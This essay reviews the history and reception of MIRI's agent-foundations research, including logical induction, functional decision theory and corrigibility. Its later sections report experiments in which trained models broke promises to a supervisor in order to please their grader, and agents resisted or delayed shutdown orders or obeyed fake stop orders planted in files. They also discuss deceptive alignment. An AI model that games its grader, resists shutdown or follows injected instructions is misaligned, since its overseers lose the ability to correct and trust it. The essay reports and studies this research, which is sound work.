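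In July 2016, a few weeks before its logical induction paper came out, MIRI promised "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" in *New paper* (2016). Two years later, Soares called logical induction an interesting hint about how probabilistic reasoning in mathematics works, but "not a full answer".

### The distance to a real machine

Nobody could run the algorithm on a serious problem, because it finds each day's prices by brute force, trying one set after another against a giant trader that keeps growing. There is also no general way to calculate how long the algorithm will take to recognise a theorem, because that would give us a way to decide whether any given statement has a proof, which logicians have long known to be impossible.

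Another problem, besides speed, is that the criterion by itself guarantees nothing about how well a real machine will reason on any day it runs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market that meets the criterion will still meet it if you set every price on day 23 to zero, or make any other change that affects only a finite number of days. A real machine runs for only a finite number of days, so such a change could affect all of them.

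The paper acknowledges most of this. It says that logical inductors, its name for reasoners that meet the criterion, "are not intended for practical use", and compares them with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but practical statistics now makes wide use of its basic recipe, which is to consult many predictors, reward the accurate ones and penalise the complicated ones. The hope was that logical induction would lead to useful methods in a similar way. The paper also sketches an experiment, with a narrow subject, a set of very simple traders and approximate prices, but leaves it for others to try. The comparison with Solomonoff shows that an impractical theory can resemble useful methods, but not that people needed the theory to find them.

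A logical inductor also lacks things that an agent would need. It spreads its effort over all of mathematics and cannot concentrate on the question that matters for a decision. Functional decision theory requires sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and the paper does not guarantee them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), MIRI's survey of these problems, cites Garrabrant's 2017 post "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory". Like FairBot, a logical inductor does not specify which goals a machine should have, so a harmful machine could use either result as well as a friendly one.

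In 2015 Soares set MIRI the target, which he called very ambitious, of developing by 2020 a version of AIXI that is fully part of its own world. He thought logical induction was a promising step towards it. Five years after the target date, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that AIXI fails as an embedded agent in the ways people had long said it did. They were still assessing progress towards a successful theory.

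## How outside experts judged the work

Few donors could follow theorems like these, let alone judge whether a correct theorem about a machine nobody could build was worth funding. In 2010 a Less Wrong post complained that people were giving money to the institute although no third party had examined its reasoning. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project organised such an examination while considering a large grant to MIRI. It published a long account of the examination because it and other funders had found MIRI unusually hard to assess.

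### The design of the 2016 review

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months. The reviewers looked at four papers and one result that MIRI had not yet written up.

| Item | Subject | Outside reviews | Inside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | A proof checker that reasons about itself | 1 | 2 |
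| Vadim Kosoy, "Optimal Predictors" (unfinished draft) | Estimating answers that are too slow to compute | 2 | 2 |
| Garrabrant and others, "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities for unproved mathematics | 2 | 2 |
| Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Forecasting when the answers arrive late | 2 | 2 |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Probabilities for unproved mathematics | 0 | 2 |

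Seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed the papers as outsiders, and four technical advisers, Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, reviewed them internally. Logical induction had no outside reviewer because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, wrote reviews of it after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and then the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

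Beckstead gave the outside reviewers and the advisers different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reprints the email in which he explained the plan. He wanted the outside reviewers to say whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. He wanted the advisers to say how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and how much doing more work of this kind would reduce the danger from AI.

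The five items were a small and lopsided sample. Four dealt with uncertainty about mathematics, and none dealt with decision theory or corrigibility. Beckstead had asked for work by newer staff partly to learn what another new employee would add, which made sense for a grant that would pay for new employees. MIRI had also put forward "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", a paper about agents that learn to predict one another. An established AI conference accepted it that year, and Soares thought outside reviewers were more likely to admire it than any of the four papers they read. Open Philanthropy left it out, perhaps because it built on earlier work with Christiano. The sample therefore probably made MIRI look somewhat weaker than it was.

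### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy summarized the reviewers' view of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The reviewers disagreed sharply about Kosoy's draft, and only the paper on proof checking clearly impressed them. Open Philanthropy likened the five items as a whole to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time. MIRI counted ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, so the comparison covers only part of its output. But MIRI had offered these items as some of its best, and it was spending $1.65 million a year.

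Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that opinions varied more than the summary suggests.

The paper that did well, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, addresses a practical problem for a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will have to check its own successor in the same way, so the first program must also show that the proofs the second one accepts are reliable. Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it can't show that the proofs of an exact copy of itself are reliable, but it can do this for a slightly weaker system. Fallenstein and Kumar used assumptions that certain enormous sets exist, and showed that a system with n + 1 of these assumptions can show that the proofs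 of a system with n are reliable. They built this series of systems inside an existing proof checker, with as many levels as the user wants.

The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and considered the results an important milestone. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on an actual self-updating program. One adviser considered the paper about as promising for AI safety as other proposals in the field. Another thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual for safety because they expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. This adviser added that people might build tool AIs instead of agents, the objection Karnofsky raised in 2012.

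"Inductive Coherence" sets a standard for programs that gradually improve their probabilities for mathematical claims, and gives an algorithm that meets it. One outside reviewer objected that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and that someone who has to stop it early probably can't tell how far its current answer is from its final one. The other reviewer wanted a natural example in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. An adviser had a similar worry about safety, which was that a program could meet the standard and still, with any realistic amount of computing, assign certainty to a claim it had never proved. The adviser also thought a program that missed many patterns could be safe if it gave its answers with suitable uncertainty. The adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, which had corrected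 a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimated the value of its options.

The outside reviewer who had worked out the running time had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers, and made the bluntest remark: "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was enthusiastic about the general subject and warned readers that the remark was based on a quick look.

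"Asymptotic Convergence" is about a forecaster who learns the right answers later and later, as happens when each computation takes longer than the one before. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on. The reviewer could not confirm the theorem, but suspected that considerable effort would repair the proof. They also thought it close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when studying a problem that exists only because computing power is limited. The other outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two".

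### Soares's answer

When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable on the whole. Soares then replied to the reviewers point by point. He conceded that the disputed proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications to close the gaps. He also agreed with nearly everything in the review that estimated a graduate student would need a day or two for the work, and he later said that the proof had taken less than a week. He disagreed with a reviewer who asked why a standard forecasting method would not do just as well, answering that the paper contains an example designed to make that method fail.

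His main defence was that the two papers by Garrabrant and others mattered only as a pair. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations, so if at most one of several claims can be true, their probabilities never add up to more than 1. The method in "Asymptotic Convergence" learns from patterns, so after seeing enough digits of pi it gives a far-off digit the same chance of being a 5 as of being a 3. The simplest ways of doing these two things turned out to conflict, and the attempt to reconcile them led to logical induction. One reviewer had not expected "Asymptotic Convergence" to lead to significant further work, but MIRI released the logical induction paper within weeks, so the reviewer was wrong, at least about the mathematics.

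Soares and the advisers agreed more about the work's usefulness for safety than the reviews suggest. Like them, he thought that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He used logic because it is the main tool mathematicians have for stating what a program will do. He traced most of the disagreement to two other questions, which no review of a proof could settle. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be much harder to make a very capable machine safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he had more faith that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

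Yudkowsky had offered a different defence in an email before the reviews began. He predicted that the techniques people could use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with them too. He saw a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. This is a fair reply to people who thought the theorems too easy, but it doesn't answer the advisers' complaint that the theorems addressed the wrong problem.

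### Whether predicting bad reviews excuses them

Soares had told Beckstead in advance what to expect. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with their response.

| Paper | Forecast: bad | Forecast: middling | Forecast: good | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive, and few people could have done it |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
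| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Sound, but of limited interest |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Easy results, with gaps in a proof |

He predicted the general tone of the reviews correctly. But he had given Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good reception, and written that he would be quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws.

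The forecast shows that Soares understood how MIRI looked to outsiders, but not that the outsiders were mistaken. Mediocre work would get lukewarm reviews, but so would excellent work that is hard to appreciate. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI expected much the same response whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is true, the reviews should not count heavily against MIRI, but a donor who sets them aside has only the opinion of MIRI's own staff in its favour. MIRI needed to name a test that would distinguish good work from poor work. Soares came nearest when he predicted, with 70 per cent confidence, that Christiano would see the two papers by Garrabrant and others, taken together, as real progress. But Christiano had worked with MIRI for years, so his approval would have been weak evidence to a sceptical donor.

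The paper on proof checking also weakens the idea that outsiders could not recognise MIRI's good work. Fallenstein and Kumar left out almost everything about AI, and the outside reviewer still saw what was new in the paper. The simplest explanation for the cool response to the other two published papers is that they were minor. Soares thought roughly the same of each one on its own.

### Why the grants grew

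Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year and wrote that someone could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy's decision to give MIRI a grant had little to do with the quality of MIRI's research. The staff distrusted their own judgment of the research because few people were clearly qualified to assess it, and because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. They wanted more people and a wider range of ideas in a very small field. They also hoped MIRI's new machine learning programme would produce better results, valued its early writing on alignment, and felt they owed MIRI something for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. The grant was similar in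 size to those they expected to give stronger academic researchers, but they warned readers not to conclude that MIRI's research alone was worth as much.

Dewey published a fuller assessment in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for this kind of research, but found no version that both persuaded them and captured what MIRI believed. He fell back on a simple argument that advanced AI will change the world enormously, and that after some point people may be unable to correct it. If designers have no satisfying account of how a machine should reason and decide, he argued, they will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. He concluded that somebody should work out such an account first. He added that this sort of basic science, which starts from confusion about something fundamental, had an outstanding record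 in other fields, citing Maxwell, Einstein and Turing.

He agreed with much of this argument but thought the research, even in a mature form, had only about a 10 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. He first lowered his estimate to 20 per cent because he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system, and because few AI researchers strongly supported the research, even among those who cared about the danger. He then halved the figure because he saw more promise in training machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano.

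Dewey still wanted the research to continue, and hardly anyone else would do it if MIRI stopped. He thought MIRI was about the right size for the job and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Like Karnofsky in 2012, he did not expect the theory to help, but he had a much higher opinion of the staff than Karnofsky had, and he thought even a 10 per cent chance that the theory would help was worth some money.

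In the comments, Soares denied that he was asking for flawless code or a proof of safety. He was worried about small early decisions that are hard to undo, such as how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which its designers settled in the early 1970s and which still causes security holes. Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. The advisers' comparisons may also have been biased, because all four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on making machine learning systems safe, and so were comparing MIRI's programme with one of their own.

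In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, not far below the figure Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) mentions a very positive new review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found such a researcher who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere.

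One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence, especially when the funder has already consulted a dozen people who were mostly unenthusiastic. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, and wrote that it would not generally make such a grant to a laboratory for this reason alone. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, and Open Philanthropy had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". In 2019 it granted another $2,652,500 and saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

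Still, the new review showed that a strong outside expert could admire MIRI's mathematics. After the first grant, a critic of MIRI had bet Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of the research would not be more favourable. The critic lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

### Philosophers on functional decision theory

Dewey assessed MIRI's decision theory, which the 2016 review did not cover. He was "pretty sure" that it was a very significant step forward for philosophy. He based this mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it, and partly on the absence of good objections. He knew that few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. Two philosophers published serious objections within about two years.

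The first expert, Wolfgang Schwarz, had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper for a philosophy journal and discussed it in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had advised the editors to allow resubmission after major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and they rejected it. Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, ignored similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, and got the rival theories wrong in several places. He denied that the editors had rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 per cent of submissions, and he thought this paper could probably have got in after a few more rounds of work.

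Much of Schwarz's report concerned what would follow if a program gave an answer that, mathematically, it cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged this as an open problem. Schwarz argued that the problem also undermined their claim that a well-known theorem supporting causal decision theory could, with little change, support their own theory. The theorem assumes that your probabilities stay consistent when you suppose that you act differently, but they don't if you suppose that a mathematical falsehood is true while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic.

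Schwarz also called functional decision theory's advice about blackmail insane. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you know you will never face a similar choice again. Under the theory, you should refuse, because a blackmailer who is good at predicting people usually won't threaten those who would refuse. Schwarz objected that the blackmailer has already threatened you, so it is too late to avoid the threat, and paying $1 would save you from ruin.

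A commenter replied that people who follow the theory seldom receive such threats and therefore do better overall. Schwarz accepted that selfish people who follow it often do better on average, but he preferred to compare how well each theory's followers do across a wide range of situations, however they got into them. He also thought it would be easier to get the same benefit by being proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in. Someone like that will refuse to pay on ordinary causal reasoning, and blackmailers will learn to leave them alone too. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a point-by-point defence on Less Wrong, calls several of his criticisms unfair or wrong.

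At Shulman's suggestion, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill described a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. She is long dead, and you are the last person in the universe. Under functional decision theory, you should still take the left box, because if your decision procedure led to that choice, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb, and you would have saved $100.

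MacAskill thought that any acceptable decision theory must tell you to choose the better outcome when you know exactly what each choice will bring. Demski, replying in the comments, wanted to judge the choice by the odds before anyone had seen a bomb. A person whose policy is to take the left box saves $100 almost every time and dies once in 10²⁴ cases. By that measure, paying the $100 is the better policy only for someone who values their life at more than $10²⁶. Demski argued that a decision problem should explain how people get into it, and that the wording of this one implies that nearly everyone with this policy finds no bomb. His calculation is correct, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that a person looking at a bomb should ignore how often other people see one.

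MacAskill also doubted that the theory gives definite advice. Applying it means considering every place where your decision procedure runs, including the predictor's simulation of you, which requires a way to tell when two physical objects run the same procedure. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. The two machines compute different things if the sign means the same in that country as it does here, but the same thing if it has the opposite meaning. MacAskill argued that nothing about the machines themselves determines which is true, so the theory's recommendations depend on an arbitrary interpretation.

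Demski replied that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because functional decision theory was a label for a family of theories, and he thought updateless decision theory was a clearer example. He also thought the older theories run into similar trouble when the decision-maker is a computer program that can prove things about its own choices. That may well be true, but it does not fill the gap in functional decision theory.

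Despite these objections, the theory appeared in a good journal. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, presented it along with new counterexamples to causal and evidential decision theory. The paper's acceptance is evidence that careful readers found the work original and competently argued, but not that they agreed with it. Schwarz remarked that the arguments he reads in published papers rarely convince him.

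### Why the verdicts differed

People were still having this argument in 2026. In June the blogger Bentham's Bulldog complained in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that the theory was too vague to recommend anything and that its supposed recommendations were extremely implausible. Nine days later *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) described the debate as an impasse and suggested that the two sides were trying to do different things.

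MacAskill had made a related point in 2019, that causal and evidential decision theory are about which act is right, while Yudkowsky and Soares often seemed to be asking which decision procedure serves an agent best over its life. Someone designing a machine would naturally ask about procedures. MacAskill expected the answer to be messy and to depend on the machine's surroundings and computing power. So he could be right about the bomb without having shown that MIRI was wrong to study how agents should be built. But MIRI's reply works only if the theory is precise enough for a designer to use, and functional decision theory was not.

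The other experts disagreed for similar reasons. MIRI did best with specialists in logic, who care most about whether a proof is correct and new. Established outlets accepted the papers by Fallenstein and Kumar and by Critch, for example. The computer scientists who reviewed Garrabrant's two papers wanted difficult or useful results, and they considered an algorithm with a doubly exponential running time neither difficult enough nor fast enough. Open Philanthropy's advisers wanted safer AI, so they could admire a proof and still prefer to fund something else.

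Karnofsky's complaint that the theory would prove irrelevant was about usefulness, so neither a journal's acceptance nor a philosopher's objection to the bomb case does much to answer it. The advisers considered usefulness, and most of them agreed with him. But their view depended on how they expected people to build advanced AI, and they were especially doubtful about MIRI's theory if deep learning produced advanced AI within 20 years.

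## Whether the theory mattered for AI as it was built

Open Philanthropy described its low opinion of agent foundations as tentative, but it reported a strong consensus behind its advisers' 2016 forecast about deep learning's role in developing transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems are built with deep learning. People still argue about whether these systems count as transformative, but no other method looks likely to produce transformative AI first.

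MIRI's theory was mostly about machines whose goals somebody had written down. Karnofsky's 2012 summary of the institute's case starts with an AI that has a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and acts to get the highest score it can. The institute wanted to find out how to write a safe utility function, but nobody writes one for a neural network. As Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, programmers choose a training objective and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the network until it does well on that objective. The finished network may pursue a goal of its own or none at all, and its makers can only find out by studying it.

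### An agent nobody had tested

Karnofsky based his objection to launching a supposedly Friendly agent partly on a comparison with cryptography made by Wei Dai, a Less Wrong commenter. Cryptographers still get their proofs and definitions of security wrong after decades of practice. Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the danger, because even if a proof captured its designers' values perfectly, those values could turn out to be catastrophic. He added that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

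Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was very hard and suggested more ways to fail. For example, a machine's values might change for the worse when it revised its ideas about what the world is made of, or even the cleverest and most careful researchers alive might not be clever enough. He concluded that the objection showed only that a theory of Friendliness could reduce the danger but not remove it, which the institute had said all along. He thought the real question was whether anyone had a safer plan.

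No one has tested Karnofsky's objection by launching an agent in reliance on a proof that it is safe, and no one is now trying to. AI companies release one system after another and try to fix what goes wrong, which is much closer to the practice he preferred. His objection was reasonable in 2012, but it doesn't apply to the way AI is now built. Yudkowsky and Soares are now at least as pessimistic as he was, which is the best case for calling the objection vindicated, but their 2025 book is about machines that have no proof of safety.

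### From Google Maps to coding agents

Karnofsky's safer plan was tool AI, and his example was Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores each for distance and traffic, and displays the best one. If you don't like it, you can change the settings or ignore it. He described any such program as two steps:

1. Calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
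2. Show the user that action, with its likely results and the alternatives.

An agent takes the same first step but then carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers could nearly always choose the version that displays the action instead, and that people should expect AGI to work this way because almost all existing software did.

Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory automatically, and trading programs place orders far too quickly for a person to approve them. He also doubted that an extremely capable tool would be safe. It might recommend a DNA sequence to cure cancer, and nobody could check the reasoning. If its designers then told it to make sure that users understood and accepted its advice, they would have given it a goal that involved people's reactions. A Less Wrong commenter gave the example of a patient who asks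 for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and close, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky thought that foreseeing such problems required the same specialists the institute wanted to train for work on agents.

Muehlhauser argued that teams have an incentive to build agents because agents are powerful, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had already answered a version of this argument. He thought anyone reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would not apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was security measures against such people.

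For a few years after the first popular chatbots, Karnofsky seemed to be winning this argument, because a chatbot displayed text and left the user to act on it. Then companies connected the same models to software that let them run commands and read the results, and began to sell them as agents, especially for programming. Karnofsky was right that calculating an action and carrying it out are separate steps, but this also made the steps easy to join. The leading companies, rather than a reckless seventh team, built agents openly because customers wanted software that would finish a job.

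Karnofsky was therefore mistaken that tools would remain the default. But many people began by approving each command a coding agent proposed and allowed it more freedom as they came to trust it, which is similar to what he had suggested in 2012 for tools that needed to collect their own data. Yudkowsky was right about what software would do but less accurate about who would be needed to build it, since companies built both chatbots and agents without the mathematicians he had in mind.

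### Whether good behaviour comes with intelligence

Karnofsky estimated a 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up meaningless or unimportant. He reasoned that, in practice, "intelligent" tended to mean doing what seemed good to the programmer. Programmers had judged Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and they could judge Apple's assistant Siri only by whether it was helpful. A successful project might therefore produce a friendly machine without anyone working on friendliness separately.

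Muehlhauser answered that a Friendly AI team would not commit to one theory and hope it stayed relevant. Its members would be experts in, among other things, which kinds of research were likely to matter as AI changed. This answer defended the team but gave little reason to think the theory would matter, because those experts might have to conclude that it should be abandoned.

Language models fit Karnofsky's picture quite well. Companies train them first to predict human writing and then to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly, so they acquire useful skills and acceptable behaviour partly through the same process. Clara Collier made a similar point in her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She argued that systems trained on human text take in human values, and that MIRI's story had hardly changed although the technology was completely different. A critic quoted her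 review in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, and Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the choice between deep learning and hand-written AI had never been central to the case for concern. He thought that deep learning, if anything, made the danger worse, because nobody designs a trained system part by part. That may be a good defence of MIRI's warnings, but a mathematical theory of agents still has to apply to the machines people build.

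An experiment from July 2026 tests Karnofsky's idea fairly directly. Like most current alignment research, it was done on trained models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points as it was trained to solve tasks, without any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what its developers intended or only what its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, would reward. These two aims usually lead to the same behavior, because graders mostly reward what developers want.

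To separate them, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. The first copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the second learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a version from late in training, the first copy broke its promise 87 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

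The training that improved the model's skills also made its honesty depend more on what it predicted the grader would reward. This result comes from one company's model, tested in artificial situations and before the safety training that a released product would get. Even so, it shows the kind of gap between ability and intention that Karnofsky expected to become unimportant.

### Learned optimisation without theorems

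Højmark and colleagues took some of their ideas from Hubinger and colleagues, whose 2019 work MIRI had supported. Hubinger and colleagues called a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective. A training process is an optimiser, and it may produce a network that is also an optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-optimiser's objective match the one used in training.

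The simplest example in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is a program that learns to reach doors in a maze where every door happens to be red. It may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and its training score will be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may skilfully find the wrong thing. The paper's greatest concern is "deceptive alignment", in which a system understands the training objective and satisfies it only to protect some other goal.

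The 2026 study cites them on this point, and describes deceptive alignment as the extreme case in which good test results are no evidence of later behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader. They did not look for an internal search, which the 2019 definition requires. They took the concern and some of the terms from the earlier work, which had no theorems for them to use.

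That vocabulary has spread well beyond safety research. As of November 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text for scientists, covered inner alignment and mesa-optimisers, using the same example of evolution and contraception that Soares had used in 2018.

Karnofsky's 90 per cent prediction was mistaken, since researchers now spend much of their time on whether a capable system's goals match its makers' intentions. The best argument that he was right is that in 2012 the institute used "Friendly" to mean a property of a goal that somebody could write down and certify, and today's models don't have goals of that sort. A model may be honest in one setting and dishonest in another, and its developers usually respond with more training and more tests. The distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI did become irrelevant in that narrow sense, but Karnofsky was wrong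 to predict that it would also seem unimportant.

### Corrigibility with and without the mathematics

Corrigibility began with mathematics, so it is a better test of whether the theory itself was useful. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) wanted a corrigible AI to accept shutdown, not deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and remain correctable as it changes.

They tried to write a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose the agent expects 100 points if it goes on working, and 10 if somebody presses the button and it shuts down. It then has a reason to stop people reaching the button. If the numbers are the other way round, it has a reason to press the button itself. One proposed repair is to add a bonus whenever somebody presses the button:

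bonus = expected points without a press − expected points with a press

Here the bonus is 90, so the agent expects 100 points either way. It gains nothing by interfering, but it also gains nothing by repairing the button if it breaks. Soares and his co-authors found no utility function that met all their conditions and described even this simple version of the problem as "wide-open".

Some people did continue the mathematics. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a theorem by Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, about an agent that can press its shutdown button, protect it or leave it alone. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it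 has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences. Thorstad doubts that this must hold, and gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He also argues that the proposed technical solutions make agents perform considerably worse.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) comes closest to connecting this theory with today's systems. It presents a formal method for altering a goal so that a machine pursuing it has no reason to resist changes to the goal. In a small simulated world, agents with the altered goal usually accepted shutdown, while agents with other goals almost never did. The paper also tested language models on a programming task in which a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intent to cheat. The models tried to avoid shutdown much less often when their instructions described the altered goal. The mathematical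 result therefore helped with a trained model, although the model received it as a written instruction.

Most experiments on shutdown use no such mathematics. *ShutdownMod*, a large study by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026), cites the 2015 paper as part of the theory that suggests agents may resist shutdown. Biyani and colleagues inserted an order to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, then watched what seven models did next. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from their real operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Some models confirmed that an order was real and carried on anyway. One, Kimi K3, asked for a delay because it had finished a repair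 but not yet submitted it.

Soares and colleagues had predicted that agents would resist for roughly this reason, because an agent that stops before finishing a task does worse on it. But on the set of tasks with the most refusals, the reason models gave most often was that the order looked suspicious. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, refusals mostly rose, and some models also obeyed fake orders hidden in the files they were reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in response to 26 of 32 fake orders. A practical agent has to obey its operator and ignore impostors, a problem that doesn't arise in a theoretical model with one genuine shutdown button.

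Thornley co-authored the paper on this experiment, so at least one person works on both the theorems and the tests. But the experiment would have run the same way if nobody had written down a utility function for a shutdown button. MIRI's contribution to it was the idea that agents might resist shutdown and that somebody should check whether they do.

It is less certain that such tests reveal a serious danger. Thorstad discusses an earlier study in which three leading models kept themselves running to finish a list of mathematics problems in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance vanished when they told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad also points out that little was at stake in the original task. The concept has proved useful to experimenters even if the worst fears behind it turn out to be wrong.

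### The end of the agent-foundations team

MIRI stopped employing its agent-foundations team at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. Managers considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as a separate group with its own funds, but decided to part ways. Garrabrant and the others were to continue as independent researchers.

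Independent work was hard to fund. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for more than a month and had opened an account for small monthly donations. A commenter calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest rate to earn a salary. A new network for agent foundations applied for grants on behalf of several former members but raised relatively little.

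Demski planned to keep working on MIRI's old question of how a machine can trust a successor smarter than itself, and on when people can trust an AI. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, reported in 2024 that researchers were still developing infra-Bayesianism, a related mathematical theory of how to reason when the world is more complicated than any hypothesis you can consider. ALTER hoped to get funding from ARIA, a British government research agency.

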